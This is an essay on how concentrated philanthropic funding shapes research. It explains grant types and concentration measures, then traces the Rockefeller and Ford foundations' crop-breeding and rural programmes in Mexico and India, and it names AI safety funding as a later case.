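# How concentrated philanthropic funding shapes research: the Green Revolution, India's population programme and AI safety

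## How foundations fund research, and what concentration means

A foundation is a private body that gives away money, usually one donor's fortune, and is overseen by its own trustees. Governments and companies pay for most scientific research, and even the largest foundations spend little by comparison. But in a young field that no ministry or company yet wants to fund, one or two foundations may supply nearly all the money. Their choices then affect which questions people study, who finds a job and which approaches go unfunded. Crop breeding in Mexico and India, population research and AI safety have all been in this position, some of them for decades.

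### Who decides, and who can object

The IRS, the US tax authority, classes charities as either public charities or private foundations. Public charities raise money from many sources. Private foundations typically get theirs from one family or company, and mostly make grants to others instead of running their own programmes. According to Inside Philanthropy's *What Is a Private Foundation?*, a charity counts as public if at least a third of its contributions come from donors who each give less than 2 per cent of its funding.

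A foundation's trustees make the final decision on grants, and the donor may choose the trustees. When the political theorist Rob Reich wrote about foundations in Boston Review, the board of the Gates Foundation consisted of Bill and Melinda Gates, Bill's father and the investor Warren Buffett. Programme officers are employees who find, judge and recommend grants in one area. In a specialised field, the officer may be the only person at the foundation who knows the subject, which gives them a good deal of power.

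Reich objects that nobody outside a foundation can overrule the people who run it. Voters cannot remove them, they have no customers to lose, and grantees who want their money have little reason to criticise them. US law requires foundations to file an annual return listing their grants and to pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, a total that can include their own running costs. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that pays out less owes a 30 per cent tax on the shortfall, and a further 100 per cent if it does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of being notified. But the rule only governs how much a foundation pays out, and leaves the purpose and the results to its trustees. Reich thinks the public has a claim here because it bears part of the cost through tax relief on charitable giving, which cost the US Treasury an estimated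 $53.7 billion in 2011.

One reply to Reich, Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, argues that rich individuals are more anomalous in a democracy than foundations, since they also enjoy tax breaks but face neither the disclosure rules nor the limits on lobbying that bind foundations. Reich himself defends foundations on two grounds. His pluralism argument is that many donors with differing tastes will pay for things that a majority would never vote for. His discovery argument is that foundations, which face no elections or quarterly results, can run long, risky experiments that the state or the market takes over if they work. He counts the Green Revolution among the successes of this kind. The pluralism argument depends on there being many donors, so in a field with one big funder only the discovery argument still applies.

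A state research council works under different constraints from a foundation. UKRI's *Our relationship with the government* describes Britain's main research funder as a public body that a government department sponsors, but whose project decisions rest on independent expert evaluation. Parliament wrote this rule, the Haldane principle, into the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*. The Act says that decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for instance by peer review. A foundation may also use peer review, but it has no duty to. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert reviewers can favour established approaches and institutions. A foundation's programme officer can fund a proposal that a panel would have rejected, but can also ignore one that a panel would have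 approved.

### Kinds of grant, and how each steers a researcher

The most common form of funding is the project grant, which ties money to a stated piece of work. The researcher submits a plan, reviewers judge it, and she then has good reason to stick to it. Core funding is money a grantee may spend as it judges best. The funder has little influence over the work from month to month, but if an institute relies on core funding, all its jobs depend on each renewal.

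Fellowships pay a person for a few years, often early in a career, and the funder chooses the people but not their experiments. An endowment is a capital sum whose investment income the grantee can spend indefinitely. After giving it, the donor has almost no further control beyond the terms of the gift. At the other extreme, a funder issuing a request for proposals announces a topic, and sometimes the methods, and researchers write projects to fit. Applicants who are turned down will also have spent several weeks thinking about the funder's question.

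Requiring a written plan in advance may limit how freely researchers work. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* (Franssen, Scholten and colleagues, 2018) compared eight awards in four strong Dutch research groups. Three were Spinoza prizes of €1.5 million, which nobody can apply for and whose winners need not say beforehand what they will do with the money. The other five were project grants of €1.25 million to €2.9 million, each won with a proposal. The prize winners changed course more freely, put money into their wider institutes, and departed further from the standard methods and ways of organising work in their disciplines. Eight cases are thin evidence, and the Spinoza goes to people already at the top, who may have been freer to begin with. But the study deliberately included unusually permissive project grants, and an ordinary grant, with a set theme and a tighter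 budget, probably constrains researchers more.

Funders who want to create a whole field combine these instruments, paying for the people, training, institutions and journals it needs as well as for single projects. This is called field-building. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2017, concluded that the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, professorships, centres, calls for proposals) often work. His fullest case is bioethics. Rockefeller Foundation money helped start the Hastings Center, the first major institute in the subject, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. He puts total spending at $10 million to $20 million up to the end of the 1970s. In 1972 no American medical school that answered a survey required a course in medical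 ethics; by 1984, 84 per cent required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser was writing for a grantmaker that hoped to build a field of its own, and he chose cases partly for their similarity to early AI safety, so his sample is not neutral. Still, the bioethics case shows that a modest sum can have a large effect where there are few other funders.

### Measuring concentration

A funder's field share is the fraction of all the money in a field that comes from it. To sum up a whole field in one number, square every funder's share and add the squares:

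$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

This is the concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It equals 1 when there is a single funder and approaches 0 when there are very many small ones. Its inverse, $1/H$, is the effective number of funders, meaning the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same index. Political scientists use the same method to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament.

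Suppose three funders put $10 million a year into a field. Funder A gives $6 million, B gives $3 million and C gives $1 million. Then

$$H = 0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46,$$

and $1/H$ is about 2.2. There are three names on the list, but the field is nearly as concentrated as one with two equal funders. Three equal funders would give an index of 0.33 and an effective number of exactly 3.

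Competition authorities use the same measure for markets. They express shares as percentages, so their scale runs to 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* sets the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800, or 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. That threshold comes from merger policy and has no special meaning for research. Any field with five or fewer funders exceeds it, whatever their shares.

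The index has two weaknesses. It ignores total funding. If A withdraws, the effective number falls only from 2.2 to 1.6, but researchers lose 60 per cent of their money. The index also depends on how one defines the field. If one includes a state council that spends $10 million on neighbouring work, A's share drops from 60 to 30 per cent although A's spending has not changed. The same problem arises in AI safety, where one can include or leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

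### Why a large share need not mean dependence

Field share describes a funder's place in a field, while grantee dependence describes how well a particular grantee could survive if its largest funder left. The idea of dependence goes back to the sociologist Richard Emerson. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he argued that one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other controls, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. The other party's power over it equals that dependence. A grantee's dependence on a funder therefore depends on the funder's share of its budget and whether another funder could step in.

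A foundation might supply $8 million of the $10 million in a small field, as grants of $200,000 to each of 40 university laboratories. Each laboratory has a budget of $2 million, most of it for other subjects. The foundation then provides 80 per cent of the field's funding but only a tenth of each laboratory's budget. If it stopped funding the field, every laboratory would survive, though many might drop the subject.

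Suppose a foundation gives $1 million a year in a field that receives $100 million a year, and all of it goes to one institute with an annual budget of $1.1 million and a method that no other funder likes. The foundation provides 1 per cent of the field's funding but 91 per cent of the institute's budget, and the institute would close within months of losing the grant. If two other foundations were ready to fund the institute, the same 91 per cent share would be much less worrying, so budget share alone is not an adequate measure.

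### Four effects and their signs

Concentrated money can do several things to a field, and each ought to leave a trace that a historian can look for.

Setting priorities is the most direct way a funder shapes research. If this is happening, the mix of topics should change after the funder's strategy changes, and again when the funder leaves. A large share of money going to the funder's favourite topic is weaker evidence, since the topic may have been popular anyway.

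Dependence can be hard to see until the main funder withdraws, or threatens to, and no replacement appears. Emerson held that power is a potential that becomes visible only when one side demands that the other do something it would rather not do.

The exclusion of dissenting approaches is harder to establish, because every funder turns down bad proposals. One has to show that competent work closed or went unfunded, which requires independent evidence of its competence, such as a favourable review or results that later held up. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) names this kind of gap and argues that elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, so research tends to rest on the assumptions and interests of privileged groups, and work that others would value stays undone. One of its examples is industrial chemistry, where a century of investment in chlorine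 compounds left alternatives undeveloped without anyone having to ban the research. The paper calls this only a tendency, and diverse funding sources are one of the things that leave room for exceptions.

Lasting capacity is the benefit of concentrated funding to weigh against its other effects. It shows when institutions outlive their grants. Parr and colleagues suggest asking whether, after an award ends, people still use the tools and data, collaborations continue, and the institutions find new sources of support. A lasting institution may, however, keep working to its founder's priorities long after the founder has lost interest.

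### Did the money change the research, or find it?

All four signs are hard to interpret for the same reason. A funder may change what researchers do, or it may choose researchers who were already doing the work it favours, and in either case an outsider would see a field that agrees with its funder.

Work on industry gives the clearest account of the second possibility. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that tobacco-funded scientists were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, but this doesn't show that they distorted their results. A company can fund scientists whose methods tend to suit it and then leave them alone, a practice known as industrial selection. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) also argues that the research record can be biased without fraud or interference. Weatherall, O'Connor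 and Bruner, who modelled how propaganda spreads through networks of scientists and policy makers in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), count selection among the subtler ways to bias a research community.

Funding only researchers who already use a method can greatly increase its share of a field. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers use method X. A foundation funds those 20, and each hires two juniors and trains them in X, while the other 80 hire nobody. The field now has 140 people, 60 of whom use X, so the method's share has risen from 20 to 43 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Showing that a funder picked only people who already agreed therefore doesn't prove that it made no difference. The case would be stronger if X had been growing just as fast without the grants.

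The parallel with industry is limited because a foundation has no product to protect. It does have convictions, though, and its officers tend to meet people who share them. Influence can also be hard to detect because of what Emerson called cost reduction, in which the weaker party in a relationship changes its own values until the stronger party's demands no longer hurt. A grantee who has done this will honestly say that nobody pressured her.

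Some kinds of evidence show a funder's influence better than others. A few statistical studies have followed the same researchers before and after a grant, or compared winners with applicants who narrowly missed. A funder's sudden exit is also informative, as are letters in which a foundation officer asks for a change of plan. Even so, the effect often remains uncertain. Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, but that it is hard to know for sure.

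### The three cases

From the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation ran a crop-breeding programme in Mexico, and later it and the Ford Foundation supported similar work in India. High-yielding varieties spread in India from the 1960s, during the Green Revolution. These were usually short-stemmed wheat and rice, bred to turn heavy fertiliser into grain without falling over. People still argue about the kinds of farming that got less attention.

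From 1952 some of the same donors paid for research on population growth, and they later advised and supported India's family planning programme. Officials there eventually worked to targets for the number of contraceptive users or sterilisations, and during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977 the state forcibly sterilised people.

AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, has relied on a few donors since 2000. Its largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. New fortunes from the AI companies may change this reliance on a few donors. In SSIR's *The New Gilded Age Needs Civic Leaders, Not Just Philanthropists*, Priya Shanker reckons that these fortunes could add hundreds of billions of dollars to charitable giving of all kinds.

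## Agricultural research in Mexico and India, 1941 to 1964: a model is built and exported

### How the foundation came to Mexico

The Rockefeller Foundation's interest in Mexican farming grew out of the public health programme it ran there in the 1930s. John Ferrell, a physician and foundation officer, decided that health work alone would not lift people out of rural poverty. Between 1906 and 1914 an older Rockefeller charity, the General Education Board, had paid agents to demonstrate better methods on farms across the American South. Ferrell, who came from North Carolina, thought that Mexico resembled the South after the Civil War and that the same approach could help. In 1933 he asked Mexico's agriculture secretary whether the foundation could assist, and the secretary politely declined. *Agrarian Crossings*, Tore Olsson's dissertation on the exchange of ideas between the South and Mexico,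 describes how Ferrell and the US ambassador, Josephus Daniels, another North Carolinian, then lobbied within the foundation for years without success.

War changed that by shutting the foundation out of much of Europe and Asia. In December 1940 Henry Wallace, the incoming US vice-president and an expert on maize, travelled through Mexico. He told the foundation's president, Raymond Fosdick, that better crops of maize and beans would do the most to raise Mexican living standards. Wallace also worried that a health programme that saved lives without adding food would leave people worse off. The foundation's officers applied the same reasoning to India ten years later.

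The foundation first sent a zoologist, Harry Miller, who spoke little Spanish and so tended to talk to landlords who spoke English. He blamed Indigenous farmers and land reform for Mexico's poor harvests, and recommended only fellowships for Mexican scientists. Serrano-Bosquet and Enríquez-Rodríguez (2024) trace how American perceptions of Mexican farming shaped the programme, but in this case Fosdick and his colleagues thought the report too skewed and sent a larger group.

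The survey commission of 1941 consisted of Elvin Stakman, a specialist in plant disease, Paul Mangelsdorf, a maize breeder, and Richard Bradfield, a soil scientist. They covered nearly 5,000 miles and sixteen states that summer. In a recent land reform, President Lázaro Cárdenas, who left office in 1940, had redistributed nearly 50 million acres, most of it as ejidos, land grants to communities of formerly landless farmers. Landowners told the commission that the ejido caused low output, but the three scientists thought ejido farmers mainly lacked good methods. They thought the foundation should supply these in order, starting with better soil, then better varieties, then control of pests and disease.

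All three surveyors were natural scientists. Albert Mann, the foundation officer who knew most about agriculture, had wanted one of them to understand farm advice services and rural social programmes, but he dropped the idea, and Olsson could not find out why. The foundation did not add an economist to its Mexican staff until 1956.

Mexico's agriculture minister, Marte Gómez, had fought in Emiliano Zapata's peasant army as a teenager and wanted to make the ejidos productive. He warned his president that programmes like this one gathered useful information for the US government, but advised him to accept it anyway. Gómez sent the foundation a formal invitation in October 1942. Its scientists would work inside the ministry as the Office of Special Studies, with test plots at the national agricultural school in Chapingo. George Harrar, a plant pathologist whom Stakman had trained, arrived in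 February 1943 as director and sole full-time employee, with a first-year budget of $30,000. More money soon followed. *Green Revolution*, an account by the donors' association Philanthropy Roundtable, puts the cost of building and equipping a laboratory at $192,800.

The foundation hired the scientists and directed their work instead of making an ordinary grant, so it had far more control than a funder has over a university laboratory. But the ministry owned the land, ran the advice service and controlled the supply of seed to farmers, and these powers turned out to matter more.

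### Carl Sauer's warning

In February 1941, before any of this had been settled, the foundation's head of social science asked for the opinion of his friend Carl Sauer, a Berkeley geographer with long experience of Mexico. Sauer replied that an aggressive group of American agronomists "could ruin the native resources for good and all" by pushing their commercial seed. He called the example of Iowa, where farmers had come to rely on a few hybrid varieties of maize, "about the most dangerous of all for Mexico". He wrote that the Americans should stay away if they could not see that.

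His fear had a practical basis. A traditional maize variety, or landrace, is a mixture of many types that farmers in one place have replanted for generations, so it suits the local rain and soil. Breeders also use it to develop new varieties. If every farmer in a district switches to bought seed, the landrace disappears and the farmers have to keep buying seed.

The foundation took some notice of Sauer's warnings, although historians have often described them as ignored. Ferrell replied that no American programme, Southern or Iowan, could simply be transferred to Mexico. *Peasant Friendly Plant Breeding and the Early Years of the Green Revolution* (Harwood 2019) shows that the first years of maize work largely avoided what Sauer feared. The commission reported that US-style hybrids were unsuitable for small farmers, who could not afford new seed every year. The breeders began by testing Mexican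 varieties to find the best one for each locality, and found that moving a native variety from one region to another could raise yields by 20 to 30 per cent. They had also collected about 1,500 landraces by 1947, and wrote in 1952 that a breeder had a duty to preserve the varieties that his own successes would displace.

Sauer had his own biases. He disliked Wallace's Department of Agriculture, which he considered a political organisation, and told Miller that its friendship with the new programme had annoyed him. Olsson also objects that Sauer described rural Mexico as a sound, settled native economy when it was in upheaval after the land reform. In 1945 Sauer complained that the foundation was promoting American methods unsuited to the country, and that it was giving more and more attention to wheat, which only the better-off ate. Still, later events supported his complaint about wheat.

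Historians disagree about how much the foundation cared about poor farmers at the start. Perkins (1990), in *The Rockefeller Foundation and the green revolution, 1941–1956*, concluded that the question of who would get the extra food reached the foundation before it started work, but that its scientists ignored it. Harwood and Olsson both found a good deal of attention to the question in the planning papers up to about 1946. Some of Harwood's evidence comes from interviews with participants in the 1960s, when they had reason to recall their intentions as good. But the maize breeding work supports his view, because breeders interested only in big commercial farms had no reason to spend years on varieties that poor farmers could replant.

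### Two maize programmes in one country

The Mexican government had its own crop research programme, led by the agronomist Edmundo Taboada. Barahona, Pinar and Ayala place him in the first of about three stages in the establishment of genetics in Mexico. From 1941 the programme's main maize station was at León, in the central state of Guanajuato. The station's head, Eduardo Limón, had a master's degree from Iowa. The government and Rockefeller Foundation programmes both bred maize for Mexico, but they hardly cooperated for most of the 1940s and 1950s.

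The way hybrid maize is bred helps explain what divided them. Maize plants normally cross with their neighbours. To make a "double-cross" hybrid, a breeder first pollinates plants with their own pollen for five or six generations, which produces uniform but feeble lines. The breeder then crosses line A with line B, and C with D, and finally crosses the two results. This can take more than ten years. Seed from the last cross grows into vigorous plants, but their offspring are uneven and yield less, so the farmer must buy fresh seed each year. Plants of an open-pollinated variety cross freely, and farmers can save their seed. A synthetic lies between the two, and is made by combining several good lines and letting them cross. It yields somewhat less than a hybrid, but farmers can replant its seed.

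The historian Karin Matchett, on whose work Harwood draws, found that Edwin Wellhausen, the foundation's maize breeder, made some conventional hybrids but put most of his effort into synthetics, while the government's breeders pursued hybrids on the strict American pattern. This is close to the reverse of older histories, which presented the Americans as promoters of hybrids for rich farmers and Taboada's group as defenders of open-pollinated maize for the poor. Wellhausen chose synthetics partly because they were quick to produce, and Mangelsdorf had pointed out that almost any variety would be an improvement. The first synthetic came out in 1948 and yielded about 30 per cent more than the benchmark variety.

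Professional rivalry kept the Mexican and American scientists apart. Some Mexican breeders did not want the foundation's varieties to displace older ones, and Mexican scientists resented well-funded foreigners who came to the ministry and questioned its methods. The Americans complained that their hosts had book learning but avoided fieldwork, though much of that complaint survives in the Americans' own recollections, which may be one-sided.

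In 1960 the government merged the Office of Special Studies with Taboada's institute to form the National Institute of Agricultural Research, known by its Spanish initials, INIA. Ángeles Arrieta, in *Mejoramiento genético del maíz en México*, credits INIA and its predecessors with essentially all official maize breeding until 1985. The foundation's Mexican rivals ran on public money, so it could not have shut them down by withholding funds, as the only donor in a field might.

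### Why wheat pulled ahead

Farmers had to hear about new varieties before they could use them. When Bradfield toured Mexico in 1943, he saw wooden ploughs almost everywhere and very little crop rotation or manuring, and he made an extension service, whose staff would visit farms to give advice, his top priority. Mexico's existing staff had no transport. They answered letters and sent out leaflets, which most peasants could not read. By 1946 Bradfield's fellow advisers and the minister agreed with him. But the foundation's liaison man, Mortimer Barrus, could not get the ministry's staff to cooperate and resigned in 1949, and Mexico had no proper extension service until 1953.

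Seed distribution went wrong too. In 1947 a new government gave the job to a National Corn Commission, which a friend of the president had set up with two associates. It favoured hybrids and did little to multiply the open-pollinated seed that the foundation had bred for small farmers. The ministry then founded a rival commission. Stakman had foreseen the problem and suggested that the foundation distribute its seed itself, though its half a dozen scientists probably could not have supplied the whole country.

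The Mexican governments of the 1940s relied on urban businessmen and large landowners. They spent public money on irrigation, wheat price subsidies and cheap credit for big farms, and expected the farms' surplus to feed the cities and finance industrial development. Small farmers had little part in this plan. The foundation's staff thought the peasants' plots of two to four hectares were too small to yield a surplus, but they kept quiet about land policy. They were Americans working for a foundation whose name was associated with oil, and they feared that speaking out would endanger the programme.

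Harrar's own views reinforced this. When two senior officers proposed adding an agricultural economist in 1946, he called the idea "dangerous". William Myers, a trustee and agricultural economist, repeatedly asked for one without success. In 1949 the foundation's president seems to have given Harrar a free hand. Two years earlier, Wellhausen had argued that the programme should start with districts that could produce a maize surplus and leave subsistence areas for later. Asked in the 1960s how to raise yields where rain was scarce, he admitted that he did not really know. As far as the record shows, no trustee voted to drop poor farmers. The staff worked where they could get results, and the trustees, who held the formal power, did not stop them.

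Wheat research offered results because wheat growers were literate, had capital and irrigation, and needed no adviser to persuade them. The government also wanted to import less wheat and was paying to increase domestic production. There were only 2 or 3 per cent as many wheat growers as maize growers, but the two crops received similar research budgets between about 1950 and 1970, so research spending per grower was roughly 33 to 50 times higher for wheat. Serious work on beans, which the commission had made a priority alongside maize, did not begin until 1949.

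Mexican wheat output trebled in ten years, and by 1958 Mexico was exporting wheat. Over the two decades to the late 1960s, wheat production rose eightfold and maize yields nearly doubled. These figures are not strictly comparable, because production also grows when farmers plant more land. In both crops, the gains came mainly from large irrigated farms. The Rockefeller Foundation claimed a success in maize. In its *Corn production in Mexico has increased steadily since 1947*, Harrar reported that Mexico had fed itself without importing maize since 1947. But the first synthetic varieties appeared only in 1948, so they cannot have ended the imports. A larger planted area or a run of good seasons may have done more.

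The biology of the two crops also made wheat easier to export. *A Practitioner's History of the Green Revolution*, which Toenniessen wrote after four decades as a Rockefeller officer, explains how Norman Borlaug, who led the wheat work, bred two generations a year. His team harvested seed in northern Mexico after the short days of winter and sent it south to the highlands to grow through the long days of summer. This halved the time needed to breed a new variety and weeded out plants that depended on a particular day length, so the survivors could grow at many latitudes. Breeders call this ability to do well in many places wide adaptation. The older practice was to fit a variety to each locality. Wheat also normally breeds true, so farmers could save the seed. In 1953 Borlaug obtained wheat descended from a Japanese dwarf, and in 1962 Mexico released the short-stemmed varieties that his team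 had bred from it.

Maize was harder than wheat to move between countries. A 1944 progress report noted that American hybrids, bred closely for one region, were complete failures elsewhere. The foundation hoped to work in many countries, and it could send Borlaug's wheat to any of them where farmers had water and fertiliser. It had no maize for poor hill farmers that it could send in the same way, and it had not found a method of reaching those farmers that worked, even in Mexico.

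Breeding for small farmers had precedents. Harwood points out that around 1900 several German-speaking states set up breeding stations expressly for peasant farmers, which raised productivity. Stakman, who knew German breeders well, had almost certainly heard of them. In the 1920s Rockefeller money had also sent Cornell breeders to Nanking, where they chose cheap methods and staple crops to suit farms of 3.5 acres. Harwood suggests that a pilot scheme for small farmers in one Mexican region would have been manageable, though he doesn't know whether anyone considered it. He and Olsson differ slightly on why the programme moved away from its original aim. Olsson gives more weight to the Cold War, which made quick increases in food a political weapon, while Harwood gives more to obstruction in Mexico and the temptation to work on easier problems. Both agree that the programme of the 1950s differed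 from the one its planners had designed. When the three advisers returned in 1962, they were disturbed to find the peasants living much as before.

### Taking the model to India

The foundation had always intended to use its Mexican methods in other countries. It began work in Colombia in 1950 and in Chile in 1955, but India was a more important goal. Chester Barnard, the foundation's president, wrote in 1951 that the balance between resources and population was a basic problem of every unindustrialised country, and that India mattered strategically as well. Perkins finds that the foundation's scientists blamed rapid population growth for both hunger and communist subversion. They proposed higher yields as the remedy.

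The foundation and the Indian government negotiated for several years before reaching an agreement in 1956. The foundation liked to back a country's strongest institutions. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the foundation's records, the Indian government preferred to strengthen weaker ones in the name of equality, and wanted more say over how the money was spent than the foundation usually allowed.

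Maize came first because Indian scientists had already started on it, although it was a minor food in most of India. At the end of the Second World War the Indian Council of Agricultural Research launched a breeding programme in the Punjab and imported more than 50 hybrids, but found that India had no seed industry able to keep the parent lines pure. In 1954 Wellhausen and Ulysses Grant, the foundation's maize specialists from Mexico and Colombia, reviewed the work. With Ralph Cummings, who later directed the foundation's Indian programme, they designed a national scheme, which started in 1957.

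The All India Coordinated Maize Improvement Project made breeders across the country test their lines in common trials at several sites, pool the results and meet every year to compare them. Previously a breeder could work for years without knowing that someone in another state had a better line. The project released four hybrids in 1961, and the government later copied the arrangement for wheat and rice. However, national trials favoured wide adaptation, because a variety that did fairly well everywhere was easier to notice than one that excelled in a single dry district.

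India's new maize was also of a kind that the survey commission had thought wrong for Mexico's small farmers. The four varieties were hybrids, so growers had to buy new seed each year. In 1963 the government set up the National Seed Corporation, with the foundation's help, to multiply and sell seed. This addressed the supply problem that had defeated the Mexican programme, but it didn't help farmers without cash to buy the seed.

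The foundation's other large project was the Indian Agricultural Research Institute, founded by the British in 1905 and later moved to Delhi. *India's Green Revolution* (Unger, 2014) describes how the foundation began in 1956 to remodel the institute on the American land-grant universities, where the same people teach and do research. Its postgraduate school opened in 1958 so that Indians could take advanced degrees in agriculture at home. The next body to be reformed was the Indian Council of Agricultural Research. It funded research, but civil servants ran it and the central institutes answered to the ministry. In 1965, after a review led by an American scientist, the government put the institutes under the council and made a plant breeder, Benjamin Peary Pal, its first director-general. These reforms resembled American practice, and American advisers had urged them, but Indian scientists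 also had an obvious interest in escaping civil service control.

### Ford's villages and Ford's districts

The Ford Foundation took a different approach in India. Douglas Ensminger, a rural sociologist from the US Department of Agriculture, ran its New Delhi office from 1951 to 1970. In the office's early years, Ford's money went mainly to community development, a national programme that India launched in October 1952. The government divided the countryside into blocks and sent out village-level workers, who each served several villages and dealt with crops, health, schooling and roads. Ford helped to pay for their training.

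The scheme spread quickly and thinly. In 1957 an Indian government committee under the politician Balwantrai Mehta found that the scheme had failed to draw out local initiative, and proposed handing rural development to elected councils. Food output was also growing too slowly for the planners. Unger stresses that they were committed to rapid industrialisation, which needed large amounts of cheap food for the towns, and that Indians as well as foreigners criticised community development.

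In 1959 a team of American specialists, assembled by Ford with the Indian government's agreement, published its *Report on India's Food Crisis and Steps to Meet It*. The team estimated that India would need 110 million tons of food grain a year by 1965–66 but would grow only 82 million at the current rate of progress. To close the 28-million-ton gap, it advised the government to treat food as an emergency, guarantee farmers' prices, supply far more fertiliser, and concentrate effort on the crops and districts that would respond best. The forecast extended the recent trend, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the assumed growth in population and incomes. Even so, officials who already favoured concentration could use the figure to support their case.

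The Intensive Agricultural District Programme, known as the package programme, followed in 1960–61. It began in seven districts and later covered fifteen. It was based on the idea that good seed does little without fertiliser, fertiliser does little without water, and farmers can use neither without credit. The programme therefore offered all of these together, with a farm plan and advice, in districts that had reliable water and working cooperatives. Ford paid for extra staff, training and equipment, and the government supplied the rest. Until short-stemmed varieties arrived in the mid-1960s, the programme had only the old tall ones, and in most districts yields rose modestly.

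Some Indian experts thought the whole approach was mistaken. Harwood's *Was the Green Revolution a Humanitarian Undertaking?* draws on Kapil Subramanian's research to describe the disagreement over water and fertiliser in the 1960s. India's irrigation officials had long tried to spread canal water over as many fields as possible, which they thought both fairer and more productive. Ford's economist in New Delhi, David Hopper, conceded that this would maximise production, but he recommended concentrating water on "progressive" areas because that would maximise profits there.

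Indian agricultural economists made the same case about fertiliser. The first few kilograms on a poorly fertilised field add more grain than the next few, and tall Indian wheats responded better to small doses than the dwarfs did. Suppose, with invented figures, that a district has 100 kilograms to share out. Putting it all on one hectare of dwarf wheat adds 1,500 kilograms of grain. Putting 20 kilograms on each of five hectares of tall wheat adds 400 kilograms per hectare, or 2,000 in total, but no single field looks impressive. Harwood believes that the promoters of the new farming wanted spectacular yields because they expected a shock to turn peasants into commercial farmers. Officials also had a practical reason to concentrate fertiliser, since towns eat the grain that farmers sell and a few large surpluses are much easier to buy up than many small ones.

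### Why land reform and cooperatives lost ground

Independent India had another strategy for its countryside, and opposition to it did not originate with the Americans. In the early 1950s the states abolished the zamindars, landlords who had collected rent on behalf of the British. The next steps were to be a legal ceiling on farm size, redistribution of the excess land, and cooperatives in which small farmers pooled land, labour and credit. In January 1959, a few months before Ford's team reported, the ruling Congress party resolved at Nagpur that joint cooperative farming should be the future pattern of Indian agriculture.

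Supporters of this programme argued that a tenant who hands over half his crop has little reason to improve the land, and that a labourer without land cannot use new seed. Reform would give both a reason to produce more, and cooperatives would give them the credit and bargaining power that tiny farms lack. Critics answered that pooled farms weaken each member's incentive to work, and that years of argument about ceilings on landholdings had made owners afraid to invest.

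Land reform failed more for political than economic reasons. Under the constitution the states made land law, and landowners and better-off farmers were powerful in the state parties. Legislators set high ceilings, allowed many exemptions, and gave families time to divide their holdings on paper among relatives. Opponents of cooperative farming formed a new party, Swatantra, within months of the Nagpur resolution. The government never pushed the reform through. Neither foundation could pass or block a land law, so it would be wrong to blame them for the reform's failure.

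The foundations made it easier for India to do without land reform. Unger quotes the historian J. R. McNeill, who wrote that the new agriculture promised to raise the incomes of landed elites and make land reform "less urgent". A minister who had failed to pass a ceiling on landholdings could now offer his supporters fertiliser. Ford's part was perhaps the larger, because it had first supported broad rural development and then moved its money and prestige to selected districts. Community development therefore lost a patron as its critics were gaining strength. But Ensminger needed Indian officials to adopt the package, and many of them wanted it to support their industrial plans. After Prime Minister Nehru's death in May 1964, a new agriculture minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, gave priority to science and price incentives and took up the dwarf wheats.

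Unger criticizes histories of the period for leaving out Indian administrators, scientists and farmers. This affects how one judges the foundations, because historians who work mainly from American archives will find American causes. The money's influence is clearest in the details of Indian policy, in which districts came first, how breeders ran their trials and how the institute taught, and much fainter in the choice of industry over villages.

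### Who was trained, and who took charge

Harrar's office had a formal training scheme from early on, and the foundation expected young Mexicans eventually to replace its own staff. By Toenniessen's count, the office had 7 foundation scientists and 22 Mexicans in 1945, and 17 and 70 about twelve years later. Harwood gives more than 100 Mexicans by the mid-1950s. The Mexican share grew on either count, but Americans directed the office throughout, first Harrar and then, from 1952, Wellhausen. Mexicans took charge when it merged into INIA. Trainees also came from other countries, and two of Borlaug's former students grew some of the first successful plots of Mexican wheat in India.

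In India the Rockefeller Foundation could build on an existing research service. The institute in Delhi was already half a century old when the foundation's money arrived. Pal, who directed it from 1950 until he took over the research council, had a doctorate from Cambridge, as did M. S. Swaminathan, the geneticist who became its director in 1966. The foundation's fellowships and the new postgraduate school mostly added more junior scientists. This existing expertise helps to explain why India could take up the dwarf wheats quickly, because its breeders could test them, cross them with local wheats and reject the ones they disliked. It also made India less dependent on the foundation than Mexico had been at the start. The Indian government paid its own scientists, could turn down advice and had other foreign backers.

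## High-yielding wheat and rice in India, 1964 to 1980: what was gained and what was dropped

### What a short stem does

Nitrogen fertiliser makes wheat grow taller and carry heavier ears. India's older wheats had long, thin stems and fell over before the harvest when heavily fertilised, which farmers call lodging, so more than a modest amount of fertiliser did them little good. Dwarf varieties of wheat and rice have genes that shorten the stem, so they stay upright under a heavy dose. They also put less of their growth into straw and can put more into grain.

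The short stem is a drawback on dry land. The dwarfing genes in the Mexican wheats also shorten the sheath that protects the shoot as it grows to the surface, so farmers have to sow in the top layer of soil, which dries out first. The crop then needs water at particular times, and without it the plants can't use much fertiliser. *The Wide Adaptation of Green Revolution Wheat* (Baranski, 2015) uses Rockefeller Foundation letters and Indian trial reports to show that the Mexican varieties disappointed in their first Indian trials, partly because they needed more irrigation and shallower sowing than the tall wheats.

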